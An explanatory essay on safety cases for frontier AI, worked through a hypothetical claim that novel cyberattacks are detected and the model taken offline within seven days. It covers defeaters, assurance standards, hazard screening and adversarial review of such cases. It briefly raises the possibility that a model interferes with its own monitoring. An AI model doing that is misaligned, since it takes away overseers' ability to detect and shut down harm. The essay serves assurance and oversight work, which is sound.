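# How safety cases for AI systems weigh the ways they could be wrong

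## What is a safety case, and how can it be wrong?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system's developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to license a reactor or release an AI model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and it goes to whoever makes the decision, such as a board or a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a starting assumption that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

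In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the test results justify the conclusion that the system is safe enough. A folder of results does not do this, and neither does a checklist of good practices or proof that the team ran the standard tests. The developer also has to state the argument's scope. An argument about a model that runs only on the company's own servers does not carry over to a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

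### From reactors to AI models

Accidents drove much of the early history of safety cases. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following detailed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not make companies think through the safety of their own systems as a whole. Britain required safety cases for offshore installations from 1992 and for railways from 1994, and the method spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles.

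Civil aviation takes the alternative approach to software. Its DO-178C guidelines list 71 objectives that the most critical software must meet. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) reports that investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, but also that nobody has a good explanation of why the guidelines work. Without one, the guidelines are hard to adapt to a new kind of system.

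Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no such list to follow and must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. This is a large part of the appeal of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer can use whatever methods suit a particular model, and that writing out the full argument helps people spot gaps in it. The UK government's AI Security Institute announced in August 2024 that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety frameworks, the company policies for assessing and limiting their models' risks.

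Safety cases are widely used and most practitioners think they work, but Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that they do. On 2 September 2006 the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which had a safety case, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had reported on the accident, called this "a pure technical failure" in a speech titled *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss and blamed a "culture of paper safety".

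Feakins and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. In the older industries, a safety case accompanies a system from early design to decommissioning and shapes decisions throughout. AI safety cases have mostly been used to justify releasing a model that already exists. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

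### The parts of the argument

The top claim of a safety case is the conclusion that everything else in it is meant to support. This claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims, and those into further sub-claims, until each is specific enough to check against evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It ends with narrower claims, for example that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks.

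Each move between levels is an argument step. Some steps divide a claim into parts (decomposition). Others replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to check (substitution). For example, a developer may infer that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities because it failed a test of that skill. At the lowest level, evidence supports a claim directly.

Each such step relies on an assumption, which the developer writes down as a side-claim. When the template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, the side-claim is that these two groups cover all attacks. This is true by definition, since "novel" here means "not conventional". The substitution step needs a side-claim that the test resembles real attacks closely enough, and no definition can guarantee that it does. Many of the problems in safety cases come from side-claims of this second kind, which is a good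 reason to state them.

### The seven-day claim

The template of Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. This argument fails for novel cyberattacks, because nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on the developer to monitor for new attacks after release, follow a protocol for revising the safety case when one appears, and keep an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

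Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template has evidence where an argument ought to be. The claim is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and three kinds of documentation hang directly beneath it, with nothing to explain how they add up to the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had by then filled in a good deal of the missing reasoning. They were applying Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues do not present the result as a strong argument. Its central fragment looks like this:

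- Claim: detecting a novel type of attack and taking the AI system offline takes at most 7 days
  - Side-claim: the three activities below follow one another without delay
  - Detection: monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day
    - Evidence about the monitoring
  - Revision: the developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection
    - Evidence about the revision protocol
  - Shutdown: the developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false
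    - Evidence: a successful test of the emergency protocol
    - Side-claim: the test was representative of real conditions

Detection and revision also each have a side-claim about their evidence, so the fragment has seven parts that somebody has to judge: three pieces of evidence and four side-claims.

The times in the three sub-claims add up to seven days (1 + 5 + 1), but Barrett and colleagues stress that these sub-claims do not entail the conclusion by themselves. A delay between one activity and the next could push the total past a week. Once the side-claim about delay is added, the seven-day claim must be true if all four statements are true, though any of them could still be false. The model can keep running during the five days of revision, because the shutdown clause takes effect only when the top claim no longer holds.

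A neighbouring branch of the argument is meant to justify the seven-day limit. Its premise is that no novel attack in the past caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and its conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack would not either. The limit on time thus becomes a limit on damage, which is much weaker than the "no risk" in the claim it is meant to support.

Barrett and colleagues expect other kinds of argument to replace inability arguments as models become more capable. That change would affect the seven-day fragment less than the rest of the template, because the fragment concerns how quickly people respond and does not depend on the model being weak.

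### Hazards and defeaters

The system can cause harm, or the argument that it is safe can fail. For example, a criminal group could use the model to devise a new kind of attack, and losses could mount before anyone shuts the model down. Engineers call a circumstance that could lead to such harm a hazard. The argument could fail because the developer rehearsed the shutdown under conditions so easy that the rehearsal proves little. A specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step may fail is called a defeater. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system.

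A safety case can reach a true conclusion through a bad argument. If the rehearsal was worthless, the argument is broken, but the model may still be harmless. Rushby illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A developer with a harmless model and a bad safety case is in Alice's position, and has no grounds for expecting to be right about the next model.

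A hazard that nobody has dealt with is also a defeater, because it is a reason to think the safety claim is false. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, lists it as one. A search for defeaters therefore includes the search for hazards but covers much more. Engineers deal with a hazard by changing the system or how people use it. But a better test or a more modest claim is sometimes enough to deal with a defeater, although Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a defeater that turns out to be true may reveal a flaw in the system as well as in the argument.

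The usual classification of defeaters, which comes from the philosopher John Pollock with a later addition by others, sorts them by which part of the argument they put in doubt. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates it with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason the conclusion is false, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason the premise is false, such as Tweety being a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even though the premise is true, such as Tweety being a juvenile of a species that flies.

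All three have counterparts in the seven-day fragment:

- Rebutting (the claim is false): attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. One such attack of a novel type is a counterexample to the sub-claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues think it quite likely that doubts about detection would hold up, not least because attackers work to stay hidden.
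- Undermining (the evidence is bad): the record of the successful shutdown test turns out to describe an earlier version of the emergency protocol. Goodenough and colleagues raise the same kind of doubt about a design review of a medical device's keypad, where the reviewed design might not be the current one.
- Undercutting (the evidence is good but the conclusion does not follow): the test happened exactly as recorded, but in a real emergency the company would not follow the protocol. Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market.

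The same doubt can fit more than one label, depending on how much of the reasoning the developer wrote down. The doubt about company behaviour undercuts the step from the test to the shutdown sub-claim. But the fragment also contains an explicit side-claim that the test was representative, and the same doubt rebuts that claim, which is roughly how Barrett and colleagues describe it. Rushby does not find the taxonomy very helpful. It does at least remind a reviewer to question three things, and the third, the inference, is easy to forget when the evidence looks solid.

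### Risk and confidence

Safety cases involve two levels of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. One is the risk that a claim describes. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The other is confidence, the degree of belief that the claim is true. A developer who claims that the risk is below that threshold could be 60% or 99% confident in the claim.

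Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that such forecasts were wrong one time in twenty. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can say that tomorrow will probably be sunny and add a confidence of 95% in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting and its track record, and it would still do so if the forecast itself were "a 30% chance of rain".

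It is hard to find an equivalent of the 95% for a safety case. A forecaster can check a prediction every day, but AI developers have released far fewer models, the arguments for releasing them differ from one model to the next, and the failures that matter most are rare. Barrett and colleagues do put numbers on the parts of the seven-day fragment, and modest doubts about the parts add up to a large doubt about the whole.

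A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all is strong and hard to believe. The claim that the chance of losses above some stated sum is no more than a few percent is weaker, and the argument for it can deserve more confidence. Stretching the seven days to thirty would also make the claim much easier to support, but the claim would protect people much less. A confidence figure therefore means little without the exact wording of the claim.

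Rushby shows how the two levels combine in a simple case. Call a system fault-free if it satisfies all its requirements, so that it never fails. A faulty system fails on any given occasion with some probability. Then:

P(failure) = P(failure, if the system is faulty) × (1 − P(system is fault-free))

The last probability, that the system is fault-free, is a degree of confidence, which assurance work aims to raise. Early nuclear regulators in effect set it to zero. They assumed that a protection system was faulty and required enough testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system was fault-free, they could have reached the same result with much less testing, by showing that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Justified confidence in an argument can therefore replace some of the testing.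 The formula also assumes that people can define what a fault would be and that the system and its surroundings are predictable. Rushby doubts that newer systems always meet the second condition, and both are hard to meet for a general-purpose AI model with millions of users.

### More doubts than anyone can investigate

A natural way to gain confidence in a safety case is to look for defeaters and deal with them, but the search has no definite end. Even for the tiny seven-day fragment, it is easy to add to the doubts above. The same staff and budget may serve monitoring, revision and shutdown, so that one bad week delays all three. The billion-dollar limit covers only financial harm, as Barrett and colleagues point out themselves. The historical record behind that limit begins at detection, so it leaves out any damage done before anyone noticed the attack. Every answer to one of these doubts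 brings new evidence and new side-claims, which can also be doubted.

Goodenough and colleagues accept that raising doubts could in principle go on forever, but write that in practice people stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible. Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding stopping point called indefeasibility, which requires that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. They list eight defeaters in their own template, leave several without a worked-out answer, and ask for research on which defeaters matter most.

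A safety team has limited staff and usually a release date, so someone has to choose which defeaters (possible reasons the safety case is wrong) to investigate, which to accept openly and which to set aside, before knowing which are real. Investigating a far-fetched defeater leaves less time for likely ones, but a defeater dismissed as far-fetched may turn out to be real.

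## Why not list every conceivable failure?

A safety team could try to list and investigate every way its safety case might fail, instead of choosing between doubts. Safety engineers disagree about how close a team should come to this and have proposed three main standards. Indefeasibility requires the team to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence by listing reasons for doubt and refuting them one by one. Proportionate assurance matches the effort spent on each doubt to its effect on risk.

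One doubt about the seven-day claim helps to compare them. The same staff might handle monitoring, revision and shutdown, so one bad week would delay all three.

### Indefeasibility

The term comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, calls a safety case indefeasible when no new information would make people retract their belief in it. Only an omniscient person could be sure of that, so Rushby offers a more realistic version, in which people cannot imagine any such information. Bloomfield and colleagues narrow this to *credible* new information.

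Defeaters can be defeated. In a standard philosophical example, we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which would undermine our belief that Tom stole it. But she has dementia and there is no twin, so our belief stands. A safety case can likewise face any number of defeaters and still be indefeasible, as long as the developer has an answer to each.

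Under this standard, the conclusion of a step must be true if its sub-claims and side-claims are true. A step that only makes the conclusion likely leaves room for a defeater, and Rushby warns in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases* that such arguments have "gaps of unknown size".

Indefeasibility is more lenient about evidence. Rushby separates "noetic" defeat, where something wrong or missing makes the evidence worthless, from "graduated" defeat, where there is less evidence than one would like. For example, rehearsing an old version of the emergency protocol provides no evidence about the current one, but a single rehearsal of the current protocol provides some evidence even if ten would have been better. Developers must eliminate noetic defeaters but only have to manage graduated ones, so indefeasibility does not require endless testing.

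A developer who accepts this standard must respond to the doubt about shared staff. The developer could add a side-claim, with evidence, that each task has enough people of its own, or weaken the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow the developer to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. The developer then has to explain in writing why the risk is tolerable, considering both its likelihood and its impact.

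### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues apply this idea to safety cases. In their view, a successful test adds confidence only if somebody can say which reason for doubt it removes.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device's keypad. They list three ways its design could cause errors: a user presses two keys at once, different users read the markings differently, or one press registers twice. They then refine each doubt into more specific ones. If the logs contain no user errors, the markings seem clear, but there may have been too few trials, or the users or conditions may have been unusual. They treat the doubt about the number of trials as eliminated and leave the other two open.

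Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) write in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that real systems almost always have some doubt that nobody can resolve, so it would be impractical to demand a case without any. If staff rotas showed that monitoring and revision overlap for a few days each month, the team could record the overlap as a residual doubt. Confidence in the seven-day claim would be lower, but the team could still present the case.

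Diemert and colleagues also concede that a list of doubts raises the question "Have all doubts been identified?" A team can argue that experienced people worked through a component's possible failures systematically, but some doubt about the list will remain, and the team should report it.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to argue directly for safety, but their method also allows an eliminative argument, in which the developer starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and refutes it. This is logically equivalent to showing that the system is safe. It also requires a complete list of the ways the system could be unsafe, so it does not solve the problem of completeness. Its advantage is psychological, because people looking for faults are less likely to see only what they hoped to see.

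### Proportionate assurance

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues call any gap in a team's knowledge that prevents total confidence an assurance deficit. Every safety case has some, and a team could "go on forever generating additional evidence" to close them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the effort spent on each deficit to reflect its risk.

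To judge that risk, the team asks two questions:

- How likely is it that the gap hides evidence against the claim? If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, for example, how probable is it that a check would find one?
- How badly would the rest of the safety argument suffer if the claim were false?

A reassuring answer to either question can be enough to accept the deficit. Otherwise the team can change the system's design, restrict its use, add an independent line of argument or gather more evidence.

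For the shared staff, the team would ask how often people are too busy to do all three jobs, and how much damage an eighth or ninth day would add. The developer might accept the overlap if losses level off after the first few days, but hiring more people would be worthwhile if losses grow quickly.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues extend this approach to AI in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety alongside other values such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical claims to the social setting, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice. They expect the argument and evidence to be more detailed when the system is more critical, novel and uncertain.

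One of their examples is a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers concentrated on sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, because these can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers penalised such changes in training, the model's figure fell to 8%, though somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough.

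A team making a proportionate safety case still has to look for hazards. Habli and colleagues want a separate argument to justify confidence that the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios, including how people generated, reviewed and updated the list. They also ask who bears the remaining risk, since a risk that looks small on average may fall on people who get no benefit from the system. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), in the same tradition, proposes a risk-focused method in which teams look for ways the system may not be safe.

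Frontier AI makes this standard hard to apply. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and so would the risk. They suggest using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, those responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This does not fully solve the problem, because if the severity really is infinite, any reduction in probability justifies any cost. The principle works only with a finite severity or a separate rule for setting aside very improbable events.

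Somebody also has to decide which harms count. Feakins and colleagues note that some work on AI safety cases covers only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. A team that sets the threshold there will put little effort into smaller failures, even those with the same cause as the large ones.

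### Who decides what is credible?

Only credible doubts count against indefeasibility, so a safety case can meet the standard despite a doubt that nobody finds credible, however damaging that doubt would be if it were true. Someone must therefore judge how plausible each doubt is before applying the standard. If the developer does this alone, the reasoning can become circular, because the developer can make its own case count as indefeasible by declaring the remaining doubts not credible. The version based on what people can imagine has a similar flaw, since a team with little imagination will find it easier to satisfy.

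Rushby considers the objection that reviewers could raise endless "nuisance" defeaters. He replies that a nearly finished case already contains answers to all credible objections, so the team can quickly dismiss a new one that repeats an old one or fails for similar reasons. This works well for variations on a familiar doubt. For example, evidence that the monitoring team can cope with illness probably also covers holidays. But Rushby's reply does not help with a doubt unlike any on record, such as the possibility that the model itself interferes with the monitoring.

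The other objection is that nobody can know whether they have thought of everything. Rushby responds by treating completeness as a claim that needs evidence. An argument that covers every hazard on a list depends on a side-claim that the list is complete, and the evidence for it is the hazard analysis, the organised search that produced the list. Reviewers can then ask which method the team used, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. Claiming that the list is complete commits the developer to a position that reviewers can challenge, while admitting that there may be other hazards does not.

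This avoids circular reasoning if the method has a track record that does not depend on the developer's opinion. Aviation has decades of experience with its methods, but frontier AI has very little, so reviewers must fall back on their own sense of what is plausible. Rushby accepts that current assurance depends on knowing and listing the possibilities, and that this is difficult for software produced by machine learning. One hope is to gather and assess some of the evidence while the system is running.

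Indefeasibility is still useful, but someone other than the developer needs to judge what counts as "credible", or set the threshold for it. Eliminative argumentation has the same weakness, because Goodenough and colleagues also stop when no further doubt seems credible. Proportionate assurance openly relies on expert judgement of likelihood, which a reviewer can at least dispute.

### The case against long lists

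A list of every conceivable failure would have no natural end. In an example Rushby borrows from the philosophy of science, a metal bar expands in proportion to the change in its temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and so on. Nobody can finish that list of exceptions, so nobody will be able to list every way a model with millions of users could fail.

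Long lists also make the important doubts harder to see. Millet, Diemert and colleagues built an eliminative safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. They describe the case as medium-sized, and its diagram has 509 nodes, the boxes that hold its claims, doubts and evidence. Hawkins and colleagues complain that safety case authors include anything that might bear on safety, some of it "just in case". The argument becomes so large that authors leave out necessary parts without noticing.

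Generating doubts is now easy. Viger, Murphy and colleagues used generative AI to produce 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of them as reasonable doubts or real errors, so somebody had to read about 128 unconfirmed doubts to find about 43 useful ones. A model could just as easily produce 10,000 defeaters, and the share worth reading might well be lower.

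A long list can also mislead reviewers. An author can fill it with trivial defeaters, refute them all and present the result as a thoroughly tested case. This is especially tempting if anyone measures confidence by counting eliminated doubts. If an author has resolved four of six doubts, adding and resolving 94 easy ones would bring the score to 98 out of 100, with the same two problems still open.

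### The case for long lists

The failures people leave out are often the ones that cause accidents. Rushby writes that systems commonly violate their critical requirements because a component, or another system they interact with, behaves in a way nobody anticipated. He attributes the Fukushima meltdown partly to an inappropriate assessment of hazards. A hazard missing from the list is never assessed, although a longer list would not have guaranteed a better assessment at Fukushima.

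Viger and colleagues' results also support this side. The two cases came from industries with long experience of safety engineering, yet an automated search found about 43 criticisms that the cases' developers accepted. The number of valid ones could be higher, because developers have reasons to reject criticism of their work.

An author who wants to finish a safety case can conveniently dismiss doubts as "implausible". Diemert and colleagues recall from the Nimrod accident inquiry that the organisations responsible for the aircraft assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They didn't have to lie, because people who already believe that a system is safe will sincerely find most doubts about it far-fetched. An AI company with a release date and a well-behaved model is in much the same position.

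A reasonable compromise is to list many doubts but investigate only a few, provided that the team records why it excluded each of the others. Writing down a doubt and a one-sentence reason for excluding it takes a few minutes. Hawkins and colleagues do this in a hypothetical safety case for an insulin pump. They list the doubt that the word processor corrupted the pump's design document, then set it aside because nobody has reported such faults and because tests of the finished pump would reveal the error.

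Another doubt is that patients might alter their pumps. The reasons for dismissing it are that patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering and that the pump's internal checks would probably detect any. These reasons would have seemed sensible at the time, but in 2015 the OpenAPS project published a design that let people with diabetes control certain older commercial pumps with home-built software. A later reader could have seen what had changed if the safety case had recorded "no reports of tampering" as a reason, but would have had nothing to check if it had left the doubt out.

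Recording the reasons for dropping a doubt lets an outsider disagree with them and makes it harder to drop one because it is inconvenient, though the reasons may still be bad.

### How planners of nuclear waste repositories screen their lists

People who plan underground repositories for radioactive waste have worked with long lists for decades. They have to argue that the waste will stay isolated for 10,000 years or more, and cannot run a trial first. They start from features, events and processes. A fault in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the slow corrosion of a waste container is a process. The procedure has four main steps:

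1. The team compiles a broad list and compares it with the lists of other programmes. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency maintains an international one for this purpose.
2. The team screens each item. It can exclude an item because it is too improbable, because it would make too little difference to the result, or because the regulations rule it out.
3. The team records the technical reason for each decision.
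4. The team combines the remaining items into scenarios and calculates how much radiation people could receive.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put a number on "too improbable" in its rule for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada. Under the rule as amended in 2009, the safety assessment leaves out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. Over 10,000 years, this adds up to about one chance in 10,000:

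10⁻⁸ per year × 10,000 years = 10⁻⁴

The rule has a separate test for consequences. The applicant may leave out a more probable item if omitting it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. The applicant can therefore leave out a very improbable event however bad it would be, and even a near-certain process if it hardly affects anyone's exposure.

Volcanic activity shows how much can depend on the cutoff. The US Department of Energy, which applied for the licence in 2008, used an average estimate of about 1.7 chances in 100 million per year that magma would reach the repository. This was just above the cutoff, so the department had to include volcanoes in its assessment. But the estimate came from a panel of experts, and its range of uncertainty extended well below the cutoff. If the average had been half as large, the department could have left volcanoes out.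 A numerical cutoff sets in advance what counts as negligible, but people can still disagree about whether an event falls below it.

The rule treats future drilling differently, because no one can estimate with any confidence how likely somebody is to drill into the repository thousands of years from now. It prescribes a scenario in which people looking for groundwater drill a single borehole through a waste container. The applicant has to calculate what would happen next, but doesn't have to estimate how likely the drilling is.

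The United States has not built the repository, and nobody could have checked a 10,000-year forecast by now anyway, so the precedent cannot show that the programme excluded the right things. It is still evidence that a large technical programme can screen a long list in an orderly way that others can criticise.

### Would this work for AI?

This kind of screening needs a broad list that many groups have checked, some basis for estimating probabilities, and a model that can calculate the effect of leaving an item out. It also needs an agreed measure of harm and a cutoff that the applicant did not choose.

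Narrow AI systems can meet some of these conditions. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The analysis identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. The system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and detect 95% of the active fires in its images of the area. Engineers can estimate whether a fault would make the system fail one of these requirements. If it would not, they have a good reason to exclude the fault by consequence.

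General-purpose models are much harder to screen. Their developers rarely specify the context of use, as Habli and colleagues point out, so there is often no defined outcome against which to calculate a fault's effect. Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. The record for any one AI model is also short and may not apply to its successor, whereas geologists can study millions of years of volcanic history. Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million threshold could serve as a cutoff, but they offered it only as an illustration.

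Excluding AI failures because they are improbable is therefore risky, at least for general-purpose models. A developer who writes "less than one in 100 million" next to a new kind of failure is mostly expressing an opinion. Excluding a failure because its consequences would be small is easier to defend where a physical or institutional limit caps the damage. As with the prescribed borehole, a developer could also assume that a skilled attacker will target the model and then work out what the attacker could achieve, without guessing how likely the attempt is.

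### Prompts for autonomous vehicles

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, handles long lists differently. It requires a safety case and gives extensive prompts about what the case should consider, with examples and common pitfalls. The prompts cover topics such as the driving environment, sensors, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. Some are mandatory, some are only recommendations, and a team can set others aside if it records an adequate reason.

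Repository screening starts with a long list and uses rules to shorten it. UL 4600 is designed more to keep a team from starting with too short a list. Its prompts need no probabilities, so they suit a field with little data, and they let a new team learn from others' mistakes. They also make it harder for a motivated author to leave out an awkward subject, because a reviewer can see which prompts are unanswered.

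The prompts give no guidance on how much work each answer deserves, and a hurried team could treat them as boxes to tick. They also cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. A first set for frontier AI could draw on incident reports and on published defeaters, such as the eight that Goemans and colleagues list for their own template. Developers would have to keep adding to the set, because a new model can fail in ways that its predecessors could not.

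## How are doubts about a safety case found and recorded?

A safety team has to search its own argument for defeaters as well as work through published prompts. It then has to record each doubt in enough detail for someone else to judge, perhaps years later, how plausible it was.

### Working through the argument piece by piece

In the method Hawkins proposes, the people writing a safety case look for flaws in each level of the argument before they write the next. They ask how each element, including the definitions, could be wrong. They then choose a response to each serious challenge and change the argument to match. Independent reviewers repeat the search at project milestones, and after release the operator keeps looking for evidence against the case.

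Hawkins wants the people who write a safety case to look for faults in it themselves. If only reviewers do this, the writers can concentrate on why the system is safe, and the design may be expensive to change by the time a reviewer objects.

The worked example is a pump that delivers insulin. The first level of its argument claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because the team has dealt with the three hazards in its log: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Going through that one level produces five challenges:

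| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document does not match the pump that the factory makes | Argue that the document is accurate, from the engineers' experience, independent review and document control |
| Somebody modifies the pump | Rebut the challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff use the pump in an unplanned way | Train the users and audit how they use it |
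| The hazard log is incomplete | Argue that the hazard analysis was rigorous, and have users report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument |

The first three challenges are to definitions (what "the pump" is and what "routine use" means), which a reader could easily mistake for background. The last two both concern gaps in the log. "The log may be incomplete" is true of any log and gives the team little to do, but the allergic reactions, which were discovered through experience with other pumps, are a specific gap the team can close.

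The same exercise on the seven-day claim would cover the word "offline". The developer can switch off its own servers within a day, but this does not stop a criminal group that has already stolen a copy of the model. It is better to notice this before spending a month collecting evidence about the shutdown protocol.

That first level of the pump argument has ten elements and produced five challenges. At the same rate, a case with 500 elements would produce about 250. Hawkins therefore asks authors to be "reasonable and proportionate" and expects some levels to raise no serious challenges. The pump is the only illustration of the method so far. Hawkins leaves trials on complex cases and trials by other developers to future work.

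### Checklists and pre-mortems

Checklists help find what a safety case has left out. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from six safety arguments, including their own work on small drones, and sorted them into seven categories. The logical fallacies category has 18 entries. One is pseudo-precision, such as calling a flight safe because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. Another is hasty generalisation, such as judging a battery fit for an eight-minute flight after two one-minute flights. The same objection would apply to a safety case for an AI system that relied on a single successful shutdown rehearsal.

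Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for arguments that an AI model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. It has four parts:

- **Fallacious reasoning.** For example, "uplift", the extra help that a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than lower down.
- **Uncertainty about the future.** Attackers may have AI tools that nobody has disclosed.
- **Completeness.** The safety case for the model and the safety case for the infrastructure around it may make incompatible assumptions.
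- **Cognitive bias.** The team may have picked an unusually difficult test, which the model fails, so that the model looks harmless.

Some of the items are more useful than others. A reviewer can look up each use of "uplift" or compare the test with easier ones. But another item is whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and any team can tick that without learning anything about its system.

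Barrett and colleagues also recommend pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and give the most likely reason. For the seven-day claim, the team might suppose that a new kind of attack ran for three weeks before anyone took the model offline. One person might suggest that an analyst noticed something odd on the second day but had no authority to wake an executive. This doubt concerns the step between detection and shutdown, so a search that examines one box at a time could easily miss it. The weakness of the exercise is that it asks for the most likely reason, so a team that also wants to consider improbable disasters has to ask about them separately.

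### Setting people against the argument

All these techniques depend on people who want to find reasons for doubt. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular answer. Barrett and colleagues worry that a developer writing a safety case for its own model will aim at a particular answer.

Their remedy is to give other people the opposite goal. They compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer argues for innocence, the prosecutor argues for guilt, and each exposes what the other would rather leave out. They propose four steps:

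0. The company assembles a varied team, including at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and experts in frontier AI.
1. The team holds regular sessions to attack its own argument, using checklists, pre-mortems and automated searches.
2. The company appoints internal challengers who know the subject but did not help to build the case.
3. Outsiders do the same. They could be testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, perhaps with a reward for each flaw they find.

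The team revises the case after each of the last three steps and records any doubts it cannot resolve, called residual doubts. Outsiders then don't have to spend time on mistakes the team could have caught itself.

The comparison with a trial makes challenges to a safety case look a little more reliable than they are. Opposite biases cancel only if the two sides are about equally strong. In a trial, the prosecutor can compel witnesses to testify, and a judge or jury decides. An outside challenger to a safety case may see only what the developer chooses to share, and the developer usually decides what to do about the objections. Opposition also doesn't remove a bias that both sides share. If the developer and the challengers all learned about cyberattacks from the same published cases, they will probably overlook the same kinds of attack.

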